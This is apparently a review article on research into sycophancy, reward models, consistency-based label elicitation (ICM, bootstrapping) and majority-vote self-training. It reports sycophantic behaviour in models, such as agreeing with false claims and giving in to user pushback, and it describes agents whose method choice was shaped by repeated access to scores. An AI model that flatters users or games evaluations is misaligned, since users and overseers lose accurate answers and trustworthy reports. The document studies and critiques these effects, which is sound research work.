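Preference datasets differ in how much they favour agreement with the user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how far each response in three sets of human comparisons supported the user's claims. They then took the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, which uses crowdworkers; 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where users of a public website vote; and 1.5 in Community Alignment,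 which draws on annotators from five countries. Ties in agreeableness were the most common result in all three.

Much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims. On invalid moral claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. The reward a model learns therefore depends on who does the rating and what they are asked to judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even justified approval could teach a model more broadly that agreement is rewarded.

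Training can still reward sycophancy when a model replaces the human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had language models turn values such as supportiveness and social harmony into grading instructions, and selected 20 values likely to reward sycophancy. They trained a small Llama model on instructions that stressed each value and on instructions that suppressed it. Stressing the values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points more than suppressing them. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

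Preference training may also contribute less to sycophancy than researchers have often assumed. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models after each stage of training. After fine-tuning on example responses, but before any preference training, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. However, the training data did favor sycophancy, since the preferred responses scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of it in all three model families.

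The models had only 3 to 8 billion weights. Much of their fine-tuning text also came from stronger models that had already had preference training, so human preferences may have influenced them indirectly at an earlier stage. Yao and colleagues found another reason why studies disagree. Base models mostly kept their answers when a user objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", while every later version gave in more often. In the Tülu 3 family, this tendency was strongest after fine-tuning on examples and fell with preference training, whereas in the OLMo 2 family it grew at each stage. A developer who dropped the reward model would therefore still face some sycophancy.

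### Where the two objectives overlap

A reward model already imposes one kind of consistency on raters' preferences. If raters prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the model implies that they prefer A to C 84% of the time. Suppose they actually prefer C to A 70% of the time. No set of scores can represent this cycle, as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out, because r(A) > r(B) > r(C) rules out r(C) > r(A). According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), scores can fit the preferences exactly if and only if the log-odds around every cycle sum to zero. Here they sum to 2.54. If raters see each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same score, so the model predicts no preference between any two of them.

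Preferences that pass this test can still be poor guides. Raters may consistently favor short answers or familiar formats, and a reward model can fit that preference perfectly even when they would have chosen differently after reading more carefully. The test also covers only answers to the same prompt. In the MSG example, the reward model ranks "safe" above "harmful" for one user and the reverse for the other, so the two rankings conflict even though each is transitive.

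The mathematics also leaves open where φ comes from. Developers can train φ on human feedback, which makes it a reward model that scores several conversations together. Raters who see both MSG conversations will probably notice the contradiction, but they may still prefer two "harmful" answers to two "safe" ones, for the same reasons they would prefer a single "harmful" answer. Even the training algorithm can be the same, since Pres and colleagues suggest using φ directly as the reward in reinforcement learning.

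A model that learns from its own judgements is a harder case. Pres and colleagues count this as consistency between a model's evaluations and its behaviour, and write it as

φ = s × log p(y | x),

where s is the score that the model gives to its own answer y. Maximising this φ makes the answers that the model approves of more probable. But suppose the model judges the two MSG conversations separately and approves of both flattering answers. It can then do very well on this φ while contradicting itself. The formula fits the definition of a consistency function, yet it has the blind spot of a reward model. In fact, any reward can be written as a φ that simply adds up separate scores. What distinguishes the rule in the MSG example is that its verdict on one answer depends on the other.

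A developer can also use consistency to produce the comparisons for training an ordinary reward model. Wen and colleagues did this with labels chosen for mutual predictability, then used the reward model to train an assistant. The reward model still scores one answer at a time, but its labels come from a pretrained model instead of human raters.

### When a model's two sets of preferences disagree

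A single language model can contain two reward models. One appears when a developer shows the model two responses and asks which is better. The other comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without fitting a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the best π gives

r(x, y) = (1/β) × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt.

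An answer's implicit reward measures how much more probable training has made it. If training doubles the probability of answer A and leaves B's unchanged, the implied chance that A is better than B is 2/3 at β = 1.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compared the stated preferences of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with its implicit reward as it trained on its own judgements. The two disagreed on about half of the response pairs in each of three rounds, as often as would be expected by chance.

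Their method, self-consistent internal rewards, trains the two preference distributions to agree. When one of them gives a response a probability above 0.7, training holds that distribution, P, fixed and adjusts the other, Q, to minimise KL(Q ‖ P) + H(Q). The entropy term H(Q) prevents the degenerate solution in which both always assign 0.5, as the confidence loss does in contrast-consistent search. But the two terms add up to −Σ Q log P, which is lowest when Q is certain. If P gives a response 0.9, the loss pushes Q to 1, so it rewards overconfidence as well as agreement. It also moves the less confident distribution towards the more confident one, whichever of them is right.

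The model then trains by DPO only on pairs where both preferences are for the same response. The table compares this with other ways of choosing the training labels, before and after three rounds. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's response to one from GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length. The other columns give accuracy on general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

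| Source of labels | Win rate | General knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's stated judgement | 10.7% → 10.7% | 59.6% → 59.3% | 35.4% → 35.6% |
| Implicit reward | 10.7% → 14.2% | 59.7% → 59.6% | 37.5% → 37.7% |
| Separate reward model | 10.2% → 15.9% | 59.3% → 59.4% | 37.2% → 35.1% |
| Self-consistent internal rewards | 10.8% → 24.9% | 60.0% → 59.7% | 36.6% → 36.5% |

The consistent model did much better on the test based on a judge's preferences, but no better on the tests with answer keys. Zhou and colleagues attribute the flat accuracy to a small learning rate and to training data largely unrelated to those tests, so the result does not rule out gains in accuracy elsewhere.

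On RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known preferences, labels on which both reward models agreed were more accurate than either model's labels alone. Some of that advantage may come from selection, since the models probably agree on easier pairs. When Zhou and colleagues removed the consistency loss from the last round, the final win rate fell from 24.9% to 22.7%. Removing the selection of agreed pairs had a similar effect.

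### Penalising claims whose support the model rejects

A forum post called *Automating Consistency* proposes keeping the reward model and subtracting a penalty for one kind of inconsistency. After the model gives reasons for a claim, the developer removes the conversation and asks the model two separate questions about each reason, whether it is true and whether it would support the claim if it were. If the model answers no to either, the original response loses much of its reward. The developer can repeat the procedure on the reasons given for each reason.

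Suppose the model tells the worried user that MSG is harmful because it damages nerves. The model might reject that claim when asked about nerve damage in a new conversation, where there is no worried user to agree with. The flattering answer would then lose its reward. The method compares what a model says under social pressure with what it says without that pressure. It doesn't need an answer key, and it can indicate which of the two MSG answers to change, which a rule that compares only those two answers can't do.

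The post describes the idea as a quick thought and reports no experiment. A model could avoid the penalty by giving vague reasons or by learning to approve every reason it sees, as with generator–validator consistency. If the model believes MSG damages nerves, it will accept that reason in any conversation, and the false answer will keep its full reward.

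## Using consistency to produce training labels

A consistency score can also replace human labels in training. Wen and colleagues' method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that are mutually predictable and don't contradict each other, then fine-tunes a base model on them. Its purpose is elicitation, or getting the model to use knowledge it already has. It works on questions with a few possible labels, such as whether a solution is correct or which of two responses is better.

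### How the search works

The search begins by giving random labels to eight examples. Without any labelled examples, the base model has little idea of the task and does barely better than chance. But when Wen and colleagues started with random labels on every example, the search often got stuck. After the start, it repeats four steps:

1. Pick an example, which may or may not have a label already. Unlabelled examples that share a question with a labelled one are much more likely to come up.
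2. Show the base model all the other labelled examples, and give this one the label that the model finds most probable.
3. Look for contradictions. If two labels conflict, try every consistent pair of labels for those two examples and keep the pair with the best score.
4. Compare the new score with the old one. If it has risen, keep the change. If it has fallen by d, keep the change with probability e^(−d/T).

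T is a temperature that starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. Early in the search, a high temperature allows some changes that lower the score, which helps the search escape from a poor set of labels. This technique is called simulated annealing, and its temperature is unrelated to the one that controls how a model samples words.

In a made-up example, the search has labelled two sums so far. It has wrongly marked "7 + 5 = 13" as true and correctly marked "9 + 6 = 15" as true. Given the other labelled sum, the base model assigns the first label a probability of 0.3 and the second 0.5. The weight α on predictability is 50, so the score is 50 × (ln 0.3 + ln 0.5), or −94.9. The search next picks "7 + 5 = 12", and the model gives "true" a higher probability than "false". But 7 + 5 cannot be both 12 and 13, so the search compares the three ways of removing the contradiction, all of which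 keep "9 + 6 = 15" marked as true.

| 7 + 5 = 13 | 7 + 5 = 12 | Probability of each of the three labels given the others | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True (contradiction) | 0.3, 0.7, 0.7 | −97.9 |
| True | False | 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 | −155.1 |
| False | True | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | −15.8 |
| False | False | 0.6, 0.3, 0.4 | −131.6 |

The correct labels have by far the best score. That score is also better than −94.9, so the search keeps both changes. Adding the new example has led the search to correct a mistake from the random start.

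Most additions help less than this. A log-probability is never above 0, so a new label lowers the total unless it makes the other labels easier to predict. If the other labels' probabilities stay the same, a new label with a probability of 0.95 lowers the score by 2.6, and at the starting temperature the search accepts it 77% of the time. The label for a harder claim, such as "17 × 24 = 408", might have a probability of only 0.55, which lowers the score by 29.9 and reduces the acceptance rate to 5%. By the hundredth round, when the temperature is about 1.8, these acceptance rates are 24% and practically zero. The search therefore tends to label easy examples before hard ones. Wen and colleagues sometimes lowered α to 20 or 30 because the search was rejecting too many labels.

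In a trial with 128 examples, the search needed an average of 2.0 to 3.9 rounds per example, depending on the dataset. When Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy on one benchmark fell only moderately, because later rounds can correct earlier mistakes.

After the search, the developer can put the labelled examples in a prompt or fine-tune the base model on them. The fine-tuned model then answers new questions one at a time, without the other labels or the consistency rules as input.

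### Results on three benchmarks

Wen and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of judgement. For TruthfulQA, the model decides whether an answer to a question about a common misconception is correct. For GSM8K, it decides whether a worked solution to a school maths problem is correct. For Alpaca, it decides which of two chatbot responses is more helpful and harmless. They used about 2,000 to 2,600 training examples for each task. They used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 for GSM8K and the 70-billion-parameter version for the other two.

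The table gives accuracy on separate test questions. The first row is the base model with a prompt but no training, and the second is contrast-consistent search, the probe used to find truth in a model's activations. The remaining rows are for models fine-tuned on labels from different sources.

| Method or source of labels | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | about 60% | about 48% | about 50% |
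| Contrast-consistent search | 63.0% | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4o's labels | 81.9% | 75.1% | 65.2% |
| One crowdworker per example | – | – | 65.5% |
| ICM labels | 90.9% | 77.0% | 68.0% |
| Correct labels | 92.0% | 78.1% | – |

On the first two benchmarks, the ICM model came within about one percentage point of the model trained on correct labels. ICM closed about 96% or 97% of the gap between no training and training on correct labels. On TruthfulQA, the smaller Llama model did moderately worse with ICM than with correct labels, so the method seems to depend on how much the base model knows.

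ICM also did much better than Llama's chat models, which had been trained extensively on human demonstrations and preferences. The comparison favors ICM, because the chat models answered from a prompt alone, while the ICM model had trained on at least 2,000 examples from the same dataset. Wen, Ankner and colleagues acknowledge in a blog post about the first version of *Unsupervised Elicitation* that the chat model had probably not trained directly on these tasks.

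The Alpaca result means something different from the other two because its "correct" label is the response that most of four human annotators preferred. The crowdworker labels each came from one person, so they include individual quirks and slips that a majority vote would remove. ICM predicted the majority's preference better than a model trained on those single votes did. This is useful for learning what people like, but it cannot show that the model reported something people would have got wrong.

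Wen and colleagues at first found their results "too good to be true". They repeated the search on a copy of the data without the labels, and one of them reproduced the findings with different code and a different base model.

### Training an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet

The first version of the paper, from 2025, described an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku that beat its human-supervised counterpart. The revised version, from January 2026, replaces it with one based on the larger Claude 4 Sonnet, whose results are closer to those of its human-supervised counterpart.

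Wen and colleagues had the base model label which response in each of 5,000 pairs was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". They trained one reward model on these labels and another on human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its products. They then used each reward model to train an assistant by reinforcement learning, over 250,000 episodes of maths, coding and instruction-following.

A reward model for Claude 4 Opus, also of production quality, graded the two assistants' responses, which scored equally well on average. The assistant trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code. It also learned faster, up to 2.5 times as fast on chat. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were better for maths and code, where answers are more clearly right or wrong. Because the grader was a reward model, the scores measure how well the responses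 fit a model of preferences, not how often they were right.

Human labels had a clearer advantage in separate tests of the reward models. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the reward model trained on 5,000 ICM labels beat one trained on 512 human labels by 6%, but it did worse on average than one trained on 5,000 human labels. On two difficult test sets, one on chat and one on mathematics, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM labels were slightly better than the same number of human labels.

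The search described above would have been impractical here, because thousands of long conversations don't fit in one prompt. Wen and colleagues used a variant that replaces prompting with fine-tuning. The base model first labeled everything. In each contradictory group, the researchers kept the model's most confident label and changed the others to be consistent with it. They then split the data into several parts and relabeled each part using a model fine-tuned on all the others. They repeated this for several rounds.

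This variant repeatedly relabels the data using the model's own earlier labels and removes contradictions. It never calculates the overall score, and it has no step for accepting or rejecting a change. The Claude experiment is therefore evidence that this simpler procedure works at scale, but it shows little about the search for a high score.

### Simpler methods recover most of the gain

In early 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, tried to find out which parts of ICM matter. (One of them, Fabien Roger, had also worked on the original paper.) They listed five possible reasons for its success:

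- examples in the prompt, even with random labels, show the model what the task is
- the model's own predictions become examples for later predictions, which is called bootstrapping
- the search labels easy examples before hard ones
- the labels have to be logically consistent
- the search maximises mutual predictability

They then built cheap methods from the first four and left out the fifth.

Each method's score was how much it closed the gap between the base model's accuracy with no examples and its accuracy with many correctly labelled ones. Prompts with random labels closed 53–93% of this gap, depending on the dataset. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought the model within one percentage point of its accuracy with correctly labelled examples. On GSM8K, a maths dataset, random labels raised accuracy by about 10 points but never above 61%, while correct labels raised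 it to 68%. So the examples helped on Alpaca mostly by showing the model the task, while on GSM8K the content of the labels mattered too.

Bootstrapping closed much of the gap. Shrivastava and colleagues had the base model label some examples without help, put eight of these in a prompt to label a new batch, and then put 128 labelled examples from that batch in the final prompt. When they also removed contradictions after each round, the method closed 83–100% of the gap. Favouring the most confident predictions added little with more than one round.

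The pattern was the same for fine-tuning. The researchers labelled 512 examples at a time, fine-tuned the model on them and used the updated model to label the next batch. Labels made with random examples in the prompt closed 62–96% of the gap between the untrained model and one trained on correct labels, while bootstrapping with logical consistency closed 91–99%. On Alpaca and GSM8K, the base model's unaided predictions almost matched correct labels after the researchers removed the contradictions.

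It makes sense that removing contradictions helps so much. Suppose a maths problem has four candidate solutions with different answers, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.55 and 0.3 of being correct. Judged separately, three count as true, although at most one can be. The rule labels only the 0.8 solution true. If that solution is correct, the rule fixes two labels without any new information about the problem. But if the 0.6 solution is correct, the rule fixes one label and makes a correct one wrong.

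A reader who was also replicating the method reached a similar view in an online discussion of the paper by Wen and colleagues. In that reader's experiments, logical consistency and the words that name the task, such as "truthfulness" or "helpfulness", were much larger factors than mutual predictability.

The comparison with ICM is not exact. Shrivastava and colleagues took ICM's results from the original paper, whose prompts ended with a stray space. Llama models usually predict a number after such a space, so the original prompts may have lowered ICM's accuracy. The simple methods used corrected prompts. They also used equal numbers of true and false examples, which a developer without labels could not normally guarantee.

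### A rule that leaks the answers

The TruthfulQA results have a more serious problem. Wen and colleagues describe a rule that two different answers to a question cannot both be true. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule actually used was stronger and came from the answer key. Two answers to the same question had to get the same label if their correct labels matched, and opposite labels if they didn't.

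One question asks for the largest European city that isn't a national capital. The candidate answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The answer key gives these four the same label, so the rule requires them to be all true or all false. A model that knows London is a capital can reject that answer, and the rule then makes it reject Saint Petersburg too, even if it knows nothing about that city.

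Labeling every answer true is also easy to rule out, because four different cities cannot all be the biggest. The search may detect this contradiction through mutual predictability alone. Deleting the labels from the data file would not have fixed the leak if the file still recorded which answers belonged together.

Nobody has measured how much of the 90.9% came from the leak. The leak may help explain why ICM's lead over GPT-4o's labels was 9 points on TruthfulQA but only 2 or 3 on the other benchmarks, since the GPT-4o labels did not use the rule. Shrivastava and colleagues kept the same rule for comparison, so the leak also helped the simple methods whenever they enforced consistency. Their results with random labels in a prompt did not depend on the leak.

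### Failed reruns, cost and larger datasets

Shrivastava and colleagues also tried to rerun ICM itself, with the published code and with settings the original researchers confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had finished labelling 256 examples. Accuracy on the dataset about authors' gender also peaked and then declined, though less steeply. Other researchers told them of similar trouble.

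A developer without correct labels could not have known to stop the search when accuracy peaked, and would have ended up with labels slightly worse than coin tosses.

Another obstacle is the number of prompts the search needs. Calculating mutual predictability takes a separate prompt for each label in the set, and the search does this at least once for every label it adds. Building a set of n labels therefore takes at least 1 + 2 + … + n prompts, or about n²/2. That is about 33,000 prompts for 256 labels, 3.3 million for 2,560 and 450 million for 30,000.

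ICM took hours to label 256 examples with the 70-billion-weight Llama on four Nvidia H200 chips. Bootstrapping labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes, or in a few minutes with shorter prompts, because the compute it needs grows only in proportion to the number of examples. Canavan and colleagues chose bootstrapping over ICM for their tests on harder datasets because it was faster and its labels were about as accurate.

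Training on consistency-based labels nearly matches training on correct labels partly because the training sets are small. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many labelled examples as Wen and colleagues used. When Shrivastava and colleagues trained on about 30,000 examples instead of 2,000, accuracy with correct labels rose by about 10 percentage points. The simple unsupervised methods gained less, and in most cases nothing. Some fell to 50–55% within one or two passes through the data, as the model trained on labels that it was making worse. Setting the labels before training and leaving them unchanged prevented the collapse but did not raise accuracy.

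Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this size, so it might do better, but their explanation would also apply to it. A few thousand correct labels mainly show a model which of its abilities to use, and the model's own labels can do that nearly as well. Tens of thousands of correct labels can teach it something new, which it cannot learn from its own guesses.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues got much weaker results on data designed to be hard. They tried to train a strong model with help from only a weak one. They spent seven days tuning four existing methods, including a form of unsupervised elicitation that starts from the model's unaided predictions. Most methods closed about a fifth of the gap between the weak model and a strong one trained on correct labels.

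AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then found much better methods. One method closed 93% of the gap on chat preferences. It gave more weight to the weak model's labels where a contrast-consistent search probe agreed with them, then rewarded the strong model for confident judgements that stayed the same when the two responses swapped places. The agents had no labels to train on, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score, so the correct answers influenced which methods they chose. When the researchers tried another of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, the gain was half a point, which could have been chance.

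### Moral judgements

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to questions with no agreed answer key. They used four open base models with 7 to 70 billion weights. In one dataset, the Commonsense Norm Bank, the model marks claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice" true or false.

In this study, a judgement is "correct" if it matches the crowdworkers' label. The Norm Bank's creators describe it as a record of what participants thought, not a standard of right and wrong. The other main dataset, ETHICS, used English-speaking annotators in the United States, Canada and Britain, and its creators discarded cases on which the annotators disagreed. High accuracy therefore means a model can predict fairly uncontroversial opinions in those groups.

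By that measure, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate on the Norm Bank for all four models, more accurate than those from the chat versions with or without examples in the prompt. For three of the four models, fine-tuning on ICM labels worked slightly better than fine-tuning on human ones. On everyday moral questions from ETHICS, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% for the smaller Llama model and from 67% to 96% for Mistral 7B. The gains were smaller on a test of utilitarian reasoning, in which the model had to judge which of two situations was more pleasant. Mistral's accuracy on that test rose from 49% to 60%.

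Alizadeh and colleagues also tested for social bias. They adapted an existing test that combines 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, for example, that women have, or should have, the right to equal pay. The base models failed to affirm the right in 12.0% of cases, the chat models in 9.9%, and ICM in 4.1%.

This last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that marks every statement as true would have no failures. Mutual predictability favours degenerate solutions like this, in which everything gets the same label. ICM may have reduced bias, or it may simply have defaulted to "true". Adding false statements about rights to the test would help distinguish these explanations.

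The study also has no comparison with random labels or bootstrapping, so it doesn't show whether the full search is necessary for moral judgements. It does show that a base model can reproduce common moral opinions without human labels. If a common opinion is mistaken, a method that passes this test would probably reproduce the mistake.

### What the consistency score itself contributed

On the original benchmarks, the explicit search for a high score seems to have added very little. Fine-tuning on ICM's labels closed about 96% or 97% of the gap on TruthfulQA and GSM8K. Combining bootstrapping with logical consistency, which takes less compute, closed 91–99% across the datasets. The methods used different starting points and prompts, so a few percentage points either way aren't meaningful, but most of the gain came from showing the model examples, reusing its predictions and removing contradictions.

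Mutual predictability may matter even when nobody calculates it. In bootstrapping, the model chooses each new label based on earlier ones, and Shrivastava and colleagues note that this often makes the labels more predictable from one another. Qiu and colleagues likewise treat bootstrapping as an approximate way of sampling coherent answers. The methods that use less compute leave out the scoring and the accept-or-reject step, but they probably still produce coherent labels.

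There is better evidence that coherent labels are useful. Wen and colleagues compared ICM's labels with a set that had the same accuracy but random errors, and the model did substantially better with ICM's labels in its prompt. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) repeated this comparison on new data in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*. Feng also worked on the original ICM paper. They used ICM to predict the views of different groups, such as the most common answer to a survey question in each of 13 countries. A label counted as correct if it matched the group's majority or most common answer.

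The 70-billion-weight Llama predicted 71.7% of the survey answers in the international dataset when given ICM's labels as examples, about the same as with correct labels. With equally accurate but less coherent labels, it predicted 67.0%. Mahbub and colleagues describe the difference as roughly eight points, but their detailed results give 4.7, and it ranged from 0 to 8.5 across four splits of the data. Random labels gave 61.4%, slightly worse than no examples. ICM's labels beat the equally accurate ones in 23 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, which is good evidence that more coherent labels help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

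One likely reason is that scattered errors make it hard to see what the labels have in common, while ICM's errors tend to follow a pattern. But a model can learn a pattern of errors as easily as a pattern of correct answers. For example, if a base model stereotypes a country, labels that fit the stereotype will be easy to predict from one another.

Mahbub and colleagues also found a use for the score that doesn't depend on the search being right. For each country, they asked for the correct labels only for the four questions with the lowest mutual predictability. Accuracy for Nigeria was then 70%, compared with 42% when they chose the four questions at random. They report this comparison only for the three countries where the differences were statistically significant, so the usual benefit is probably smaller.

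None of these comparisons shows whether ICM's search produces better labels than bootstrapping, because the alternative labels were deliberately made less coherent. A direct test would compare ICM's labels with bootstrapped ones after removing contradictions from both, on data whose consistency rule doesn't come from the answer key. So far, the evidence supports using coherent labels but doesn't justify the compute that ICM's search uses to find them.

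## Rewarding answers that agree with one another

A developer can get training labels more simply by asking a model the same question many times and treating the most common answer as correct. This works only if agreement among the answers is evidence that they are true. Philosophers have debated when agreement counts as evidence, often using the example of witnesses to a crime.

### Two witnesses and ten suspects

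Suppose a crime has ten equally likely suspects, one of whom is John. A witness names the culprit half the time and otherwise names one of the other nine at random. If the witness names John, the probability that he is guilty rises from 0.10 to 0.50, because a correct accusation against him (0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05) was as likely as a false one (0.90 × 0.5/9 = 0.05).

If a second, equally reliable and independent witness also names John, the probability rises to 0.90. Two witnesses who are both wrong will rarely pick the same innocent person, so two false accusations against John are only a ninth as likely as two correct ones. But if the second witness merely copied the first, the probability stays at 0.50. And if both witnesses picked a name at random from all ten, it stays at 0.10, even though they agree.

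Agreement counts as evidence when the witnesses are independent and each does better than chance. The chance rate depends on the number of options. A witness who is right half the time beats chance when there are ten suspects, but not when there are two.

The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that agreement can make a story credible even when each teller is unreliable, provided that each has some credibility. Laurence BonJour replied in 1985 that agreement between independent tellers was enough, even if none had any credibility individually. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes later proofs by Michael Huemer and Erik Olsson that Lewis was right under the usual definitions. If two reports are independent given the facts, and neither changes the probability of a claim by itself, the two together don't change it either.

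Roche, in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, defends BonJour by reading him as discussing witnesses whose reports are as likely to be false as true. John's case fits that description, since the probability of his guilt is 0.50 after one accusation and 0.90 after two. But each of those witnesses is already well above chance. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in 2003, and Olsson in *Against Coherence* in 2005, proved that even with independent and partly reliable witnesses, no general measure of how well reports fit together guarantees that the better-fitting set is more likely to be true.

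### Repeated samples from one model

Samples from one model are independent only in the sense that one draw doesn't affect the next. They all come from the same probabilities, so when the model is likely to answer a question wrongly, most of its samples will be wrong.

Suppose a model gives the right answer 90% of the time on four-fifths of a set of yes-or-no questions, and 10% of the time on the rest. A single sample is right 74% of the time. If 16 models with that accuracy made independent errors and all gave the same answer, they would almost certainly be right. But when 16 samples from this one model agree, they are right only 80% of the time. Their agreement shows that the model strongly favours one answer, which it does on both kinds of question.

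In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate two sources of error in majority votes. A small sample may miss the model's most probable answer, and that answer may itself be wrong. More samples fix only the first problem and can make the second worse. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time with 5 samples, 21% with 15 and about 5% with 65. Wang and colleagues point out that a decisive majority looks the same whether its answer is right or wrong.

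In practice, how often a model gives an answer still helps predict whether that answer is correct. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drew 64 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-3B and found that the most frequent answers were generally correct and the rarest were mostly wrong. Answers of intermediate frequency could be either.

### Training on the most common answer

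Prasad and colleagues sample eight solutions to each problem and treat their final answers as votes. They pick a solution with the most common answer as the preferred one and a solution with the least common answer as the rejected one. At first, they keep only problems on which the top answer gets at least half of the votes. They then train with a version of direct preference optimization that gives more weight to pairs with a wider vote margin. If the preferred answer has six votes and the rejected one has one, the pair gets a weight of 5/8. They also have a model write new problems, and use the same voting to filter out those that don't produce consistent answers.

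The table gives accuracy for Llama 3 8B after two rounds of training, on grade-school maths (GSM8K) and competition maths (MATH).

| Source of preferences | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.2% | 14.5% |
| Public reward model | 50.1% | 18.1% |
| The model's own votes | 63.9% | 19.7% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 20.3% |

Training on answers chosen by vote worked nearly as well as training on correct answers on both benchmarks. On a set of logic puzzles, voting raised the instruction-tuned version's accuracy from 11.6% to 18.1%, slightly above the much larger Llama 3 70B. Most of that gain came from easy puzzles, and accuracy on hard ones rose only from 0.4% to 2.5%. Requiring 70% of the votes instead of half made the labels more accurate, but it left fewer than 700 training pairs for MATH, and accuracy after one round was 14.8% instead of 17.4%.

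*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) instead uses reinforcement learning, and trains the model on the test questions without their answers. The model writes 64 solutions to each question. Solutions with the most common final answer get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The most common answer is recomputed throughout training, so the rewarded answers change with the model. The table gives accuracy before and after training on two American maths competitions (AIME and AMC), a sample of 500 MATH problems and a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

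| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own votes for the MATH-500 questions, it did almost as well on the test as when they trained it on the correct answers. Training on one benchmark also improved its results on the others, so it had not just memorised its votes.

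Some of these gains probably came from fixing faults other than poor reasoning. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged over 2,300 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, its accuracy on those problems was 71.2% and its solutions averaged 624 tokens. A model that does worse on easy problems than on harder ones may be rambling or failing to state its answer in the expected form. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that researchers who claim better reasoning should at least show that their trained models beat the original models prompted with a few solved examples.

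### How wrong labels can give mostly correct rewards

At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was correct on only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". The model's wrong answers varied so much that, even when the majority answer used as the label was wrong, most of them didn't match it and correctly got no reward.

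Suppose the correct answer is 12 and a model gives ten answers. Two are 7, one is 12, and the other seven are all different and wrong. The vote picks 7, so both 7s get a reward and the only correct answer gets 0. Seven of the ten rewards are still correct, because the other seven wrong answers also get 0. High reward accuracy is therefore weak evidence that training is moving a model towards the truth on a given question.

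### How a 40% answer becomes unanimous

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) calculate the effect of training when the same answer keeps winning the vote. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, one full round of training multiplies the odds of the majority answer by up to e^(1/β). Here β is the strength of the penalty, so a higher β means a weaker push towards reward. The other answers become proportionally less likely.

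Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time, the correct answer 35% of the time and a third answer 25% of the time. The wrong answer has the most votes, though not a majority. At β = 1, its odds grow by a factor of 2.72 each round.

| Full rounds of training | Wrong answer | Correct answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 64.4% | 20.7% | 14.8% |
| 2 | 83.1% | 9.8% | 7.0% |
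| 3 | 93.1% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

With further rounds, the wrong answer's share approaches 100%. Real training takes smaller steps, but He and colleagues prove that it reaches the same result if the winning answer never changes and its share keeps rising. Recovery also gets harder because training can't reward an answer that the model doesn't give, and after five rounds, a batch of 64 samples has a 69% chance of containing no correct answer.

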